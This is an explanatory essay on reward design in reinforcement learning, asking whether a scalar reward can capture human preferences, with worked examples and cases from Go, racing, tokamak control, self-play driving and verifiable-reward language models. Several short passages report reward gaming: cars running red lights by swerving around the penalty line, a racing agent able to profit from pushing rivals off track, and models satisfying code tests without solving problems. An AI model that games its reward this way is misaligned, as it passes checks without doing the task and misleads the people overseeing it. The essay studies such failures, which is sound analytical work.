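# Can a reward function capture everything a person wants?

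## What it means for a reward to match what a person wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, cool data centres and answer questions in a chat window. In each case, somebody had to turn what a person wanted into a rule for assigning rewards, and the program then worked out for itself how to behave.

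Some people believe that a reward function designed with enough care can capture everything a person wants. To test that claim, we first need to define what it means for a reward to match those wants.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward function scores that step with a reward. In the standard setting, the reward is scalar, meaning it is a single number rather than a list, and Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones.

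Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* uses a very small example, in which a robot stands on a grid of squares, one of which is the goal. The state is the robot's current square, and each action is a move of one square up, down, left or right. We can assume that a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go right until the edge, then go up". When the robot follows a policy from its starting square to the goal, the sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

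Suppose the designer wants the robot to reach the goal as soon as possible. Knox's reward for this is −1 for every step until the goal. A robot that starts four squares away and goes straight there collects −4, and one that wanders for ten steps collects −10. This total, called the return, is the travel time with a minus sign in front.

Designers often make later rewards count for less. They pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and compute the return as

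$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The choice of discount factor γ can change which trajectory has the higher return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the thirtieth step adds only about 0.47 to the return, less than a reward of 1 on the first step. Without discounting, the reward of 10 adds ten times as much as the reward of 1. For this reason, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) always treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair.

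When chance affects the outcome, a policy leads to a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. Suppose the short route has a wet patch. Half the time the robot crosses it and arrives in four steps, and half the time it slides back and needs ten. The expected return of taking the short route is the average of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability: 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−10) = −7. A dry detour of six steps has a return of −6, so it is the better choice under this reward. If the robot slipped only one time in four, the short route would average −5.5 and be the better choice. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

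### Two orderings

A reward function therefore ranks trajectories by return and lotteries by expected return. A person also ranks outcomes and gambles by preference. Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks distributions of outcomes the same way as the person with a stake in the result. Muslimani and colleagues allow for degrees, defining reward alignment as the extent to which a reward function preserves human preferences.

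Nothing in this definition mentions learning. One can check whether two orderings agree with pencil and paper, before any agent exists.

A driving example that both sources use shows why the match has to cover lotteries. The car has three possible outcomes, and a designer chooses rewards that add up to a return of 10 if it arrives safely, 0 if it stays parked and −50 if it crashes. These returns rank the outcomes as nearly everyone would.

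Now add a lottery: a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4.$$

Four is more than zero, so this reward ranks a drive with a one-in-ten chance of a crash above leaving the car parked, while most people would rank them the other way. The reward orders five of the six pairs among the three drives and the lottery correctly. Muslimani and colleagues convert such counts into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is about 0.67 here, where 1 would be full agreement. But the one pair it gets wrong determines whether an unreliable car should be driven at all.

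A designer who sets the crash reward at −50 has accepted, probably without noticing, any crash risk below one in six for the sake of getting there. If p is the probability of a crash, setting off and staying parked have equal expected reward when 10(1 − p) − 50p = 0, which gives p = 1/6. To reverse the ranking of the 90/10 lottery, the crash reward must be below −90. For a person who would accept a risk of one in a million and no more, it must be about −10 million. All these values put the three drives in the same order, so someone who asked only which drive is better could not tell the values apart.

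Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the same point in general terms in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Error-free comparisons between trajectories give only ordinal information, meaning they show which trajectory is better but not by how much. In an environment that involves chance, that isn't enough to determine even the best policy.

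### How strong a match?

Saying that the two orderings agree is a stronger or weaker claim depending on what they rank. The reward's ordering might match the person's only on which policy is best, or on the ranking of every policy in a given environment, or on the ranking of every lottery. Each requirement is stricter than the last, and it is easy to find rewards that meet one but fail the next.

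**The same best policy.** Suppose the reward in the dry-floor grid is changed to 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. A robot does best by never wasting a step, so the best policies are the same as before. Knox still classes this reward as misaligned, because its return counts wasted moves and the designer cared about time. For example, one robot starts four squares from the goal, takes two steps the wrong way and then six the right way, and arrives in eight steps. Another starts from the same square, bumps into a wall three times, then walks straight to the goal and arrives in seven. The designer prefers the seven-step trip, but the new reward gives the first robot −2 and the second −3, so it ranks the slower trip higher.

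A reward that only gets the best policy right may not be enough, because agents often don't find that policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find it, so it may be prudent for the reward to rank all policies in the order the person prefers. Muslimani and colleagues add that an agent that learns while it is already driving or delivering behaves imperfectly for much of its life, and all of that behaviour affects the people around it.

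**The same ranking of policies.** Changing the reward for a wrong-way step to −2 and leaving the reward for a bump at −1 fixes the grid example. The two robots now collect −4 and −3, which puts them in the right order, and every other pair that starts from the same square is also ordered correctly. This is an instance of potential shaping, an old technique for giving an agent hints without changing the task. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, here minus the distance to the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the middle terms cancel and only the one for the starting state remains. The proofs in *STARC* (2023) confirm that every policy's expected return changes by the same constant, so the ranking does not change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the common start is necessary, since some choice of Φ will reverse the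 order of two lotteries that begin from different distributions of starting states.

How much freedom does a ranking of policies leave? According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by multiplication with a positive number, or by something called S′-redistribution (or by some combination of these). S′-redistribution sounds technical, but the car will do as an illustration. Suppose the car and the road are such that setting off always means a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Compare the original reward with a second one, in which arriving is worth 5 and crashing costs only 5:

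| Reward | Arrive | Stay parked | Crash | 90% arrive, 10% crash | 60% arrive, 40% crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | −50 | 4 | −14 |
| Redistributed | 5 | 0 | −5 | 4 | 1 |

On this road the agent can set off or stay, and both rewards value these options at 4 and 0, so every policy has the same value under both. But the rewards assign very different values to a crash. On an icy road, where the odds are 60 to 40, an agent maximizing the original reward stays parked, while one maximizing the redistributed reward sets off.

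The strictest of the three demands is that the reward give **the same ranking of all lotteries** over possible trajectories as the person does. This includes the person's view of the icy road, even if the car never meets ice. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards that rank all these lotteries alike can differ only by positive scaling, by potential shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ, and by arbitrary changes to steps the agent can never reach.

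A reward completely captures what a person wants only if it matches their preferences over all lotteries. Matching their ranking of policies is not enough, because that ranking applies to one environment, and environments change. Skalse and colleagues prove this for a training environment and a second environment with different transition probabilities. There is always another reward that has the same average as the true one at every step in training, but has any average one chooses in the second environment at every step where the probabilities differ. An agent could therefore perform perfectly in a driving simulator using a reward that is worthless on real roads.

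Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is too high for some purposes. If a reward is used only to compute the best policy for one fixed environment, any reward with the same best policy will do. An engineer whose warehouse robot never leaves its warehouse may need little more than this. The engineer's success then shows that the reward was good enough for the warehouse, but it doesn't show that the reward fully captures anyone's preferences.

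### Why the size of the numbers doesn't matter

Multiplying every reward in the driving example by 100 doesn't change the order of the options. The returns become 1,000, 0 and −5,000, and the lottery is worth 400, but the order stays the same because every expected return scales by the same factor. The indifference point also stays at one in six, because it depends only on the ratio between the gain from arriving and the loss from crashing.

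In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow terms from linguistics to argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Rewards are a notation whose meaning is the preferences they stand for. Two sets of numbers that lead to the same preferences mean the same thing, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

Adding a constant to rewards is riskier than multiplying them by a constant. Adding 3 to the return of every trajectory doesn't change how the trajectories rank, but adding 3 to the reward of every step can change their ranking, because long trajectories gain more than short ones. In the grid, an extra 2 per step turns −1 into +1, and the robot's best plan is then to stay away from the goal for as long as it can. Knox states that such a shift leaves the best policies unchanged on the condition that all possible trajectories from each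 state have the same length. Tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or fails usually don't meet this condition.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning has a well-known conjecture about whether there is always a reward that matches a person's ordering. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed this conjecture, called the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well described as trying to maximize, on average, the sum of the scalar rewards that an agent receives over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the hypothesis to Sutton in 2004 and to Michael Littman in 2017.

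The claim that a reward function can capture everything a person wants is too loose to prove or refute without a definition of a goal. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something, and they ask what form her goal might take. They consider a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours, and a partial ordering of trajectories. Each form requires something different of the reward function. For example, if Alice only sorts behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable, she expresses no preference among the acceptable ones.

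*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition much closer to the lottery match. It defines a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a finite record of what someone observed and did. The goal is defined independently of the environment, which determines which histories can happen. Under this definition, the reward hypothesis is that for any such preference relation, there is a reward function and a discount, which may vary from step to step, that together rank policies as the preferences do. The paper proves that this holds when the preferences obey five axioms, but not for preferences in general.

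Bowling and colleagues pair the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The hypothesis matters to the field because, if both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

The hypothesis is only that a suitable reward exists. Muslimani and colleagues note that it doesn't address the practical difficulty of designing one. There may well be a reward value for a crash that exactly matches a given person's attitude to risk, even if nobody, including that person, knows what it is.

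### Five premises

The claim that a reward can be designed to completely capture what people want is therefore several claims. People who rely on it to build an agent that does what they want need all of the following to be true.

1. **The preferences can be expressed as a scalar reward.** This is the reward hypothesis, or as much of it as survives the axioms. If it fails for some preference, then no reward for that preference exists, and a cleverer designer won't help.

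2. **Human preferences are of that kind.** A theorem about preferences that obey certain axioms is silent about whether anyone's preferences obey them. Knox's definition of alignment takes for granted that people have an ordering over outcomes and lotteries. That may be true of three drives and one gamble. It's a good deal less obvious for a choice between, say, a city's air quality and its rents.

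3. **Designers can write or learn the right numbers.** Somebody has to arrive at the figure for the crash. They can write it by hand, or fit a reward to human demonstrations and judgements. Skalse and colleagues describe the manual way as often very challenging for complex tasks, and they show that the learned way commonly leaves several rewards which fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

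4. **Small errors are tolerable.** In practice the numbers will be somewhat off, and the reward used in training is then a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. How much this matters depends on where the error sits. A crash at −50 where the person's own figure is −100 flips one comparison in six in the driving example, and with it the decision to drive.

5. **Training on the reward yields the wanted behaviour.** Knox separates the problem someone gives to a learning system from the solution that the system arrives at, and uses the term outer alignment for a problem that matches what people want. A designer can get the problem exactly right and still end up with an agent that does something else.

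Evidence about one premise may have no bearing on another. For example, a proof that some preference has no matching reward doesn't show whether it is hard to find the reward for a walking robot. Working systems provide evidence about several premises at once. If a designer writes a reward, trains an agent on it and gets the behaviour they wanted, then the proxy was close enough and the training worked for that task. How far such a case supports the larger claim depends on the task and on how much people wanted from it beyond the score.

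## Tasks where a hand-written reward produced the wanted behaviour

The case for hand-written rewards is based on systems that work. Knox counts Go, chess, poker, StarCraft and data-centre cooling among reinforcement learning's large successes. Newer systems steer simulated cars and prove theorems. How far these systems show that a reward function can capture everything a person wants depends on what their designers wanted and how much of it they left out of the reward.

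### Go and chess

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. It had learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a new version, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without such records. The researchers gave it the rules of the game and a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and let it play against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

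Knox describes the same idea with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If a policy wins 60% of its games, its expected return is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is the probability of winning. For a player who cares only about winning, this reward matches the player's ranking of every lottery, which is the strictest kind of match. This match is easy to get because, with only two outcomes, a lottery is just a chance of winning, and such a player always prefers the bigger chance. Rewards of 10 and −50 would give the same ranking. The self-driving car was harder because it had a third outcome, staying parked, and somebody had to decide exactly where that lay between arriving and crashing.

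Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, treats chess as a very limited domain in which a designer can write down the player's preferences exactly. The player cares about protecting the queen only so far as it helps to win, so the reward can ignore the queen. But Van Roy assumes that every game ends in a win or a loss, and Knox also rules out stalemates. Real chess games often end in draws. DeepMind's AlphaZero drew 839 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program.

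AlphaZero's reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which makes a certain draw worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. That suits a player collecting tournament points, since a draw usually earns half a point. A player who must win the last round to take the title needs a different reward for a draw, even though the rules of chess are the same. She would rather take a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of losing than accept a draw, but under AlphaZero's reward, that gamble has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for a draw.

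AlphaGo tended to give away points late in games that it was winning, because it received the same reward for a win by half a point as for a win by twenty. People who use a Go program to study their own games often care about the score, which AlphaGo's reward did not include. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that also takes the expected score into account.

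### Racing without fouls

Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy drives cars in a realistic racing video game. A driver alone on the track wants little more than a fast lap, which a single number can measure. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) rewarded progress along the course and penalised leaving the track or touching the walls. Sophy then set faster lap times than three of the world's best players.

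For races against other cars, the designers added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby rivals. Sophy could earn this bonus by pushing a rival off the road at a corner, so they also penalised collisions of any kind, with separate penalties for running into the car ahead and for other unsporting contact. The penalties had to be high enough to stop Sophy from barging through, but not so high that it gave way whenever another car came near.

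In July 2021, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four human drivers by 86 points to 70. The researchers then enlarged the network, adjusted some of the rewards and trained against a better mix of opponents. In October, Sophy won by 104 points to 52.

Wurman and colleagues call racing's rules of sportsmanship "under-specified". When two cars touch, human stewards decide from the circumstances who was at fault, and drivers often dispute the decision. Sophy's collision penalties were a substitute for that judgement. They worked well enough by the standards of the first October race, but nobody had turned the stewards' idea of fairness into a formula.

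### Holding a plasma in shape

Physicists study nuclear fusion in tokamaks, ring-shaped vessels in which magnetic fields hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a controller in simulation and then used it to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne.

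The physicists wanted the plasma to have a certain current, position and shape, without overloading the coils. The designers turned the error on each target into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores into a single reward.

The scores for current and shape can be combined in more than one way, and the choice affects which controllers are rated highest. Suppose one controller scores 0.9 on the current and 0.1 on the shape, and another scores 0.5 on both. An ordinary average gives each of them 0.5. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, gives the first 0.3 and the second 0.5. Degrave and colleagues used combinations that give more weight to the worst score, so that a controller couldn't make up for a useless shape with a perfect current. By choosing the formula, the designers decided which trade-offs between these goals physicists would accept.

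On the real machine, the controller kept the root-mean-square error in the position of the plasma's edge to within a centimetre. It produced several shapes that interest fusion researchers and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. In a follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional controllers, including a lasting error in the plasma current. Their changes to the method improved the accuracy of the shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut the time needed to learn a new task to a third or less.

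The controller's job was to produce plasma shapes that physicists had chosen because they had reasons to think them useful. None of the targets was fusion power, which is the reason for building tokamaks. The controller's success shows that the reward described the shapes well, but it takes plasma physics to determine whether they were the right shapes to ask for.

### Driving learned without human examples

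Driving has no final score that shows who did well, but Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy with a hand-written reward and no human driving data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, copies of the same policy control up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, an arrangement called self-play. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

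The reward is a sum of nine terms. The agent gets 1 for each waypoint or destination it reaches, plus a little for moving forward. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, straying from its lane, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. It also loses a tiny amount as time passes. In training, the simulator gives each agent its own random weights for most of these terms, so some agents are cautious and others will run a red light to arrive sooner. The policy receives these reward weights as an input, so a user can choose a driving style afterwards without retraining.

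The policy beat the best earlier systems on three independent driving benchmarks. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8 against a previous best of 92.2. In simulation, with the weights set for caution, it covered about 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't really comparable because the simulated cars had near-perfect information and met only cars driven by the same cautious policy.

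Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also measured how closely the policy resembled human driving in recorded scenes. The policy scored 0.62, the recordings scored 0.72, and a policy that kept every vehicle still scored 0.50. A later driving paper, *SPACeR* (2025), warns that self-play policies which maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people and fail to coordinate safely with them.

The reward's nine terms leave out some things people want from a driver, such as letting an ambulance through, signalling before a turn and waving another driver into a gap. Some of the weights are also odd. With the cautious weights, a collision at 10 metres per second carries a penalty of 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4, which equals the reward for four waypoints, and the penalty for running a red light equals the reward for one. Few people would accept a crash in exchange for four waypoints. But a good driver in the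 simulator can almost always reach the waypoints without crashing, so the agent rarely faces that choice and the odd weighting does little harm.

Discounting could make running a long red light more rewarding than waiting. The discount factor was 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and a one-minute wait reduces it by about 18%. Suppose an agent expects a further return of 4 and is penalised 0.5 for running a light. It loses 0.13 by waiting ten seconds, so it waits, but it would lose 0.73 by waiting a minute, so it drives through. The designers dealt with this by changing the training environment instead of the reward. They kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, and they report that the policy coped with longer ones later.

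Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run it on real roads. On the main set of routes in CARLA, another of the three benchmarks, their two models scored 30 and 29 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their models were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on different maps, so the reward can't explain the whole gap, but it is the likely cause of two of the failures.

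In the Tartu simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the agent received a penalty for touching it. The line didn't cover the oncoming lane, so some cars learned to swing into that lane, drive around the line and run the red light without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% of them to this behaviour. Most of the others happened because CARLA counts violations differently from their simulator.

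The second failure involved stop signs. The Tartu map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers didn't penalise the car for driving over either. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the car drove on when it had nobody to give way to. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The reward matched what the researchers wanted at a yield sign, but the benchmark tested whether the car stopped at stop signs.

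### Answers and programs that a computer can check

Since late 2024, many of the new examples have come from language models. A language model usually has no simulator to act in, but a program can easily check some of its answers and reward the correct ones. *Tülu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On an arithmetic problem, for example, the program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. As with a win in Go, the expected return is then the probability of success.

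In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with a reward for correct answers and a minor requirement to put its reasoning between markers. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran its code against a set of tests. During training, the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

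The reasoning that led to those answers was hard to read. R1-Zero mixed languages, often within a single solution, and the reward did not discourage this because a correct final answer earned the full reward whatever came before it. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The company reported that this addition made the model slightly worse at solving the problems but made its reasoning easier to read, and it kept the added reward.

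Like the driving reward, DeepSeek's fix implicitly sets how much one goal counts against another, because it adds the reward for accuracy to the reward for using the right language. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution entirely in the wrong language scores 1 + 0, the same total as a wrong solution entirely in the right language, which scores 0 + 1. Someone with a translator would much prefer the correct solution. The tie doesn't matter as long as the model can be both correct and readable, but the small loss in accuracy suggests that it could not always be both.

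A final-answer check also rewards lucky answers, such as when a model makes two mistakes that cancel out. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. Models have also learned to satisfy tests without solving the problem. For requests where no program could grade the result, DeepSeek instead used a reward model trained on human preferences.

### What a proof checker certifies

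Mathematicians care about the whole argument, so checking only the last line isn't enough, and having people read proofs is expensive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao dismissing the idea of using human graders in training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Software called a proof assistant can check proofs instead. In Lean, the most widely used one for this purpose, a mathematician writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and the computer checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results.

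Google DeepMind built a training system, AlphaProof, around that check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then practised proving or disproving these statements, and Lean checked which attempts had worked. Many of the translations were faulty, but that mattered little in training, because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem and Lean could still check the proof.

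DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people had translated into a formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, though some took it up to three days. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement is the one a person meant. A person had to do that as part of the hand translation. It is easy to get this wrong. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this while formalising a claim about differences will end up with a theorem about something else. A translator might also write down conditions that no number satisfies. Every claim about the numbers meeting those conditions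 is then true, because there aren't any, so Lean will correctly accept a proof of whichever claim the translator had in mind.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger body of work in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, arranged in 372 families of related results. The release doesn't establish what reward trained the model, so it is more informative about checking than about reward design. It is a good test of checking because only some of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, about 42% according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

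Lean checks proofs well, but mathematicians also want several things it doesn't check, including novelty. After OpenAI released an earlier batch of results in August, specialists told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones drew on ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Lean doesn't check citations, and it can't confirm how a proof was produced. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

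A proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth having, since it would also accept a proof that some arbitrary fifty-digit number is composite. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. People made that selection, both when they picked the 4,000 problems and when they sorted the output.

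### Conditions the successes share

Explanations of why these rewards worked often cite five features, though few of the cases have all five. The features are that the return equals the thing wanted, a program can verify the outcome, the world is closed (nothing outside the rules or the simulator can affect the result), the people concerned agree on what counts as success, and designers can revise the reward with little effort when it goes wrong.

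| Case | Return equals the thing wanted | Program verifies the outcome | Closed world | People agree | Cheap revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes for a win; a draw needs a judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes, on who won | Yes |
| Gran Turismo | Nearly, in a time trial; no, in a race | Times and positions, not fault | Yes | Not always on fouls | Yes |
| Tokamak | For the chosen targets | Yes, from measurements | In training only | Within the project | Yes |
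| Self-play driving | No | Crashes and progress, not courtesy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maths answers and code | For the final answer or the tests | Yes, for what the tests cover | For most contest problems | On answers, less on style | Yes |
| Lean proofs | For the formal statement | Yes | Yes | On validity, not on value | Yes |

The first feature, a reward equal to the goal, makes Go a persuasive example, but it is less common than it looks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reached the top of three driving benchmarks with a return that combined waypoints, lane-centring and penalties for jerk, a sum nobody wants in itself. A reward can evidently work without being equal to the goal, provided that the policies that score well under it also do well at the task.

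In every case, a program could check part of the result, and in most cases people had to judge the rest. Stewards judged Sophy's contact with other cars, readers noticed that R1-Zero mixed languages, and mathematicians had to check that formal statements meant what they should. Without an automatic checker, progress is limited by how quickly experts can review the work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review for an earlier set of research-level problems.

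A closed world protects the designer from outcomes they didn't think of. In Go, for example, no move can change how the winner is decided. The tokamak controller is the only agent here that moved from its simulator to a physical machine. Its designers prepared for this by using rewards and early termination to keep it out of regions where they didn't trust the simulation. Gigaflow has stayed in simulation, and its authors say they would need techniques for transferring the policy to reality before anyone could make claims about its driving in the physical world.

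People usually agree on who won a game, but even driving benchmarks differ on what counts as good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA punishes running a red light almost as severely as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and penalises hard braking, so the same action loses points on one and can gain them on the other. Mathematicians agree on whether a formal proof is valid, but they disagree about much else in OpenAI's release. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the proofs, and according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), it asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community can't use. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* describes some researchers who expect the results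 to speed up discovery and others who object to the release of so many proofs at once with so little time to examine them.

Easy revision is the only feature fully present in every case, and it probably deserves more credit than it gets. Gigaflow's designers trained many policies, watched videos of the crashes and fixed the coding errors and numerical inaccuracies that had caused some of them. These fixes changed the simulator, not the reward, but a stripped-down version trained in under 20 minutes, so a change to the reward would also have been quick to try. Sony had three months between its defeat and the rematch. A plasma in the TCV lasts a few seconds at most, so a bad controller spoils one short experiment and the team can try again the same day. Van Roy quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about giving a purpose to a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". The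 designers of all these systems could interfere as often as they liked, so they didn't have to get the reward right the first time. Sony and DeepSeek both changed theirs along the way.

### Captured preferences or convenient tasks?

Researchers chose many of these tasks because the reward was easy to write. In Go, the reward can depend simply on who wins. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a few lines of code can mark it. DeepSeek trained on mathematics and programming because it could check the answers by rule. If success at such tasks were the only evidence, it would show that rewards work where preferences are simple enough to write down, which hardly anyone disputes.

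The sample is also skewed because it includes only successes. Knox found that driving researchers have also published rewards that rank a crash above staying parked, but nobody cites those as proof that rewards capture preferences. OpenAI's release is better in this respect because it gives the number of problems posed. However, its figure of 372 families from about 4,000 problems measures the rate of success at finding proofs, not the share of what mathematicians want that a checker can express.

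Researchers can make tasks checkable as well as find ones that already are. Checking a proof used to require a human referee, but after people spent years building Lean and its library, a computer could do much of the refereeing. The same might happen in other fields, which is the best reason to expect the list of successes to grow. But in the cases so far, people have still had to handle the parts of the goal that couldn't be built into the checker. Somebody still picks the theorem and reads the formal statement to see whether it is the right one. Making a task checkable moves this judgement to an earlier stage and may usefully reduce it, but doesn't put it into the reward.

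Self-play driving is harder to dismiss as a conveniently chosen example. Nobody has a complete account of what people want from a driver, yet a rough reward produced a policy that did very well on tests its designers hadn't trained it for. This is evidence that a reward can be useful without being exact, but not that this reward's nine terms capture anyone's preferences about driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open and suggest tuning them afterwards, as "an additional alignment step", to bring the policy closer to an ideal recorded driver.

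Chess allows a cleaner test, because one can keep the rules fixed and change only what the person wants. Suppose a club player wants a practice partner who plays like a person at her own level, rather than a machine that beats her every game or a strong program that makes occasional random blunders. The game is still a closed world and a program can still verify who won, but a reward of 1 for a win is now the wrong reward. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a program called Maia. Maia was trained without a reward for winning. It learned from millions of online games to predict the move that a human player of a given strength would make.

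## When preferences can be written as a scalar reward

A reward of 1 for a win doesn't suit the club player who wants a human-like practice partner, but some other reward might rank practice games exactly as she does. Bowling and colleagues showed that, under their reading of the reward hypothesis, such a reward exists if and only if the person's preferences obey five axioms. Four of the axioms concern gambles and have been standard in economics since the 1940s. The fifth concerns time and lets a designer split the value of a whole run into a reward for each step.

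### Four axioms about gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked what conditions a person's choices between lotteries must meet for a single number to represent the value of each lottery. The usual modern version of their answer has four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues apply to lotteries over histories. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

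**Completeness** means that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who says "either is fine" when offered an apple or a banana is indifferent, which satisfies completeness. But a person choosing between a job abroad and staying near an ill parent may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent. A rough test is to add a small bonus, such as twenty dollars, to one option. The bonus would decide the matter for someone who was indifferent, but it is unlikely to settle the choice between the job and staying near the parent.

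**Transitivity** means that a commuter who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to walking, also prefers the train to walking. Otherwise no set of numbers could represent the commuter's preferences, because the train's number would have to be higher than the bus's, the bus's higher than walking's, and walking's at least as high as the train's.

Under the **independence** axiom, a person prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. For example, suppose two friends toss a coin to choose between the cinema (heads) and a restaurant (tails), and one of them picks the restaurant in advance. If she prefers Thai food to Italian, she should pick the Thai restaurant, because her choice makes no difference if the coin lands heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest imagining that the coin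 has already landed but nobody has looked at it. Economists at first found this axiom implausible, and goals with hard constraints can violate it.

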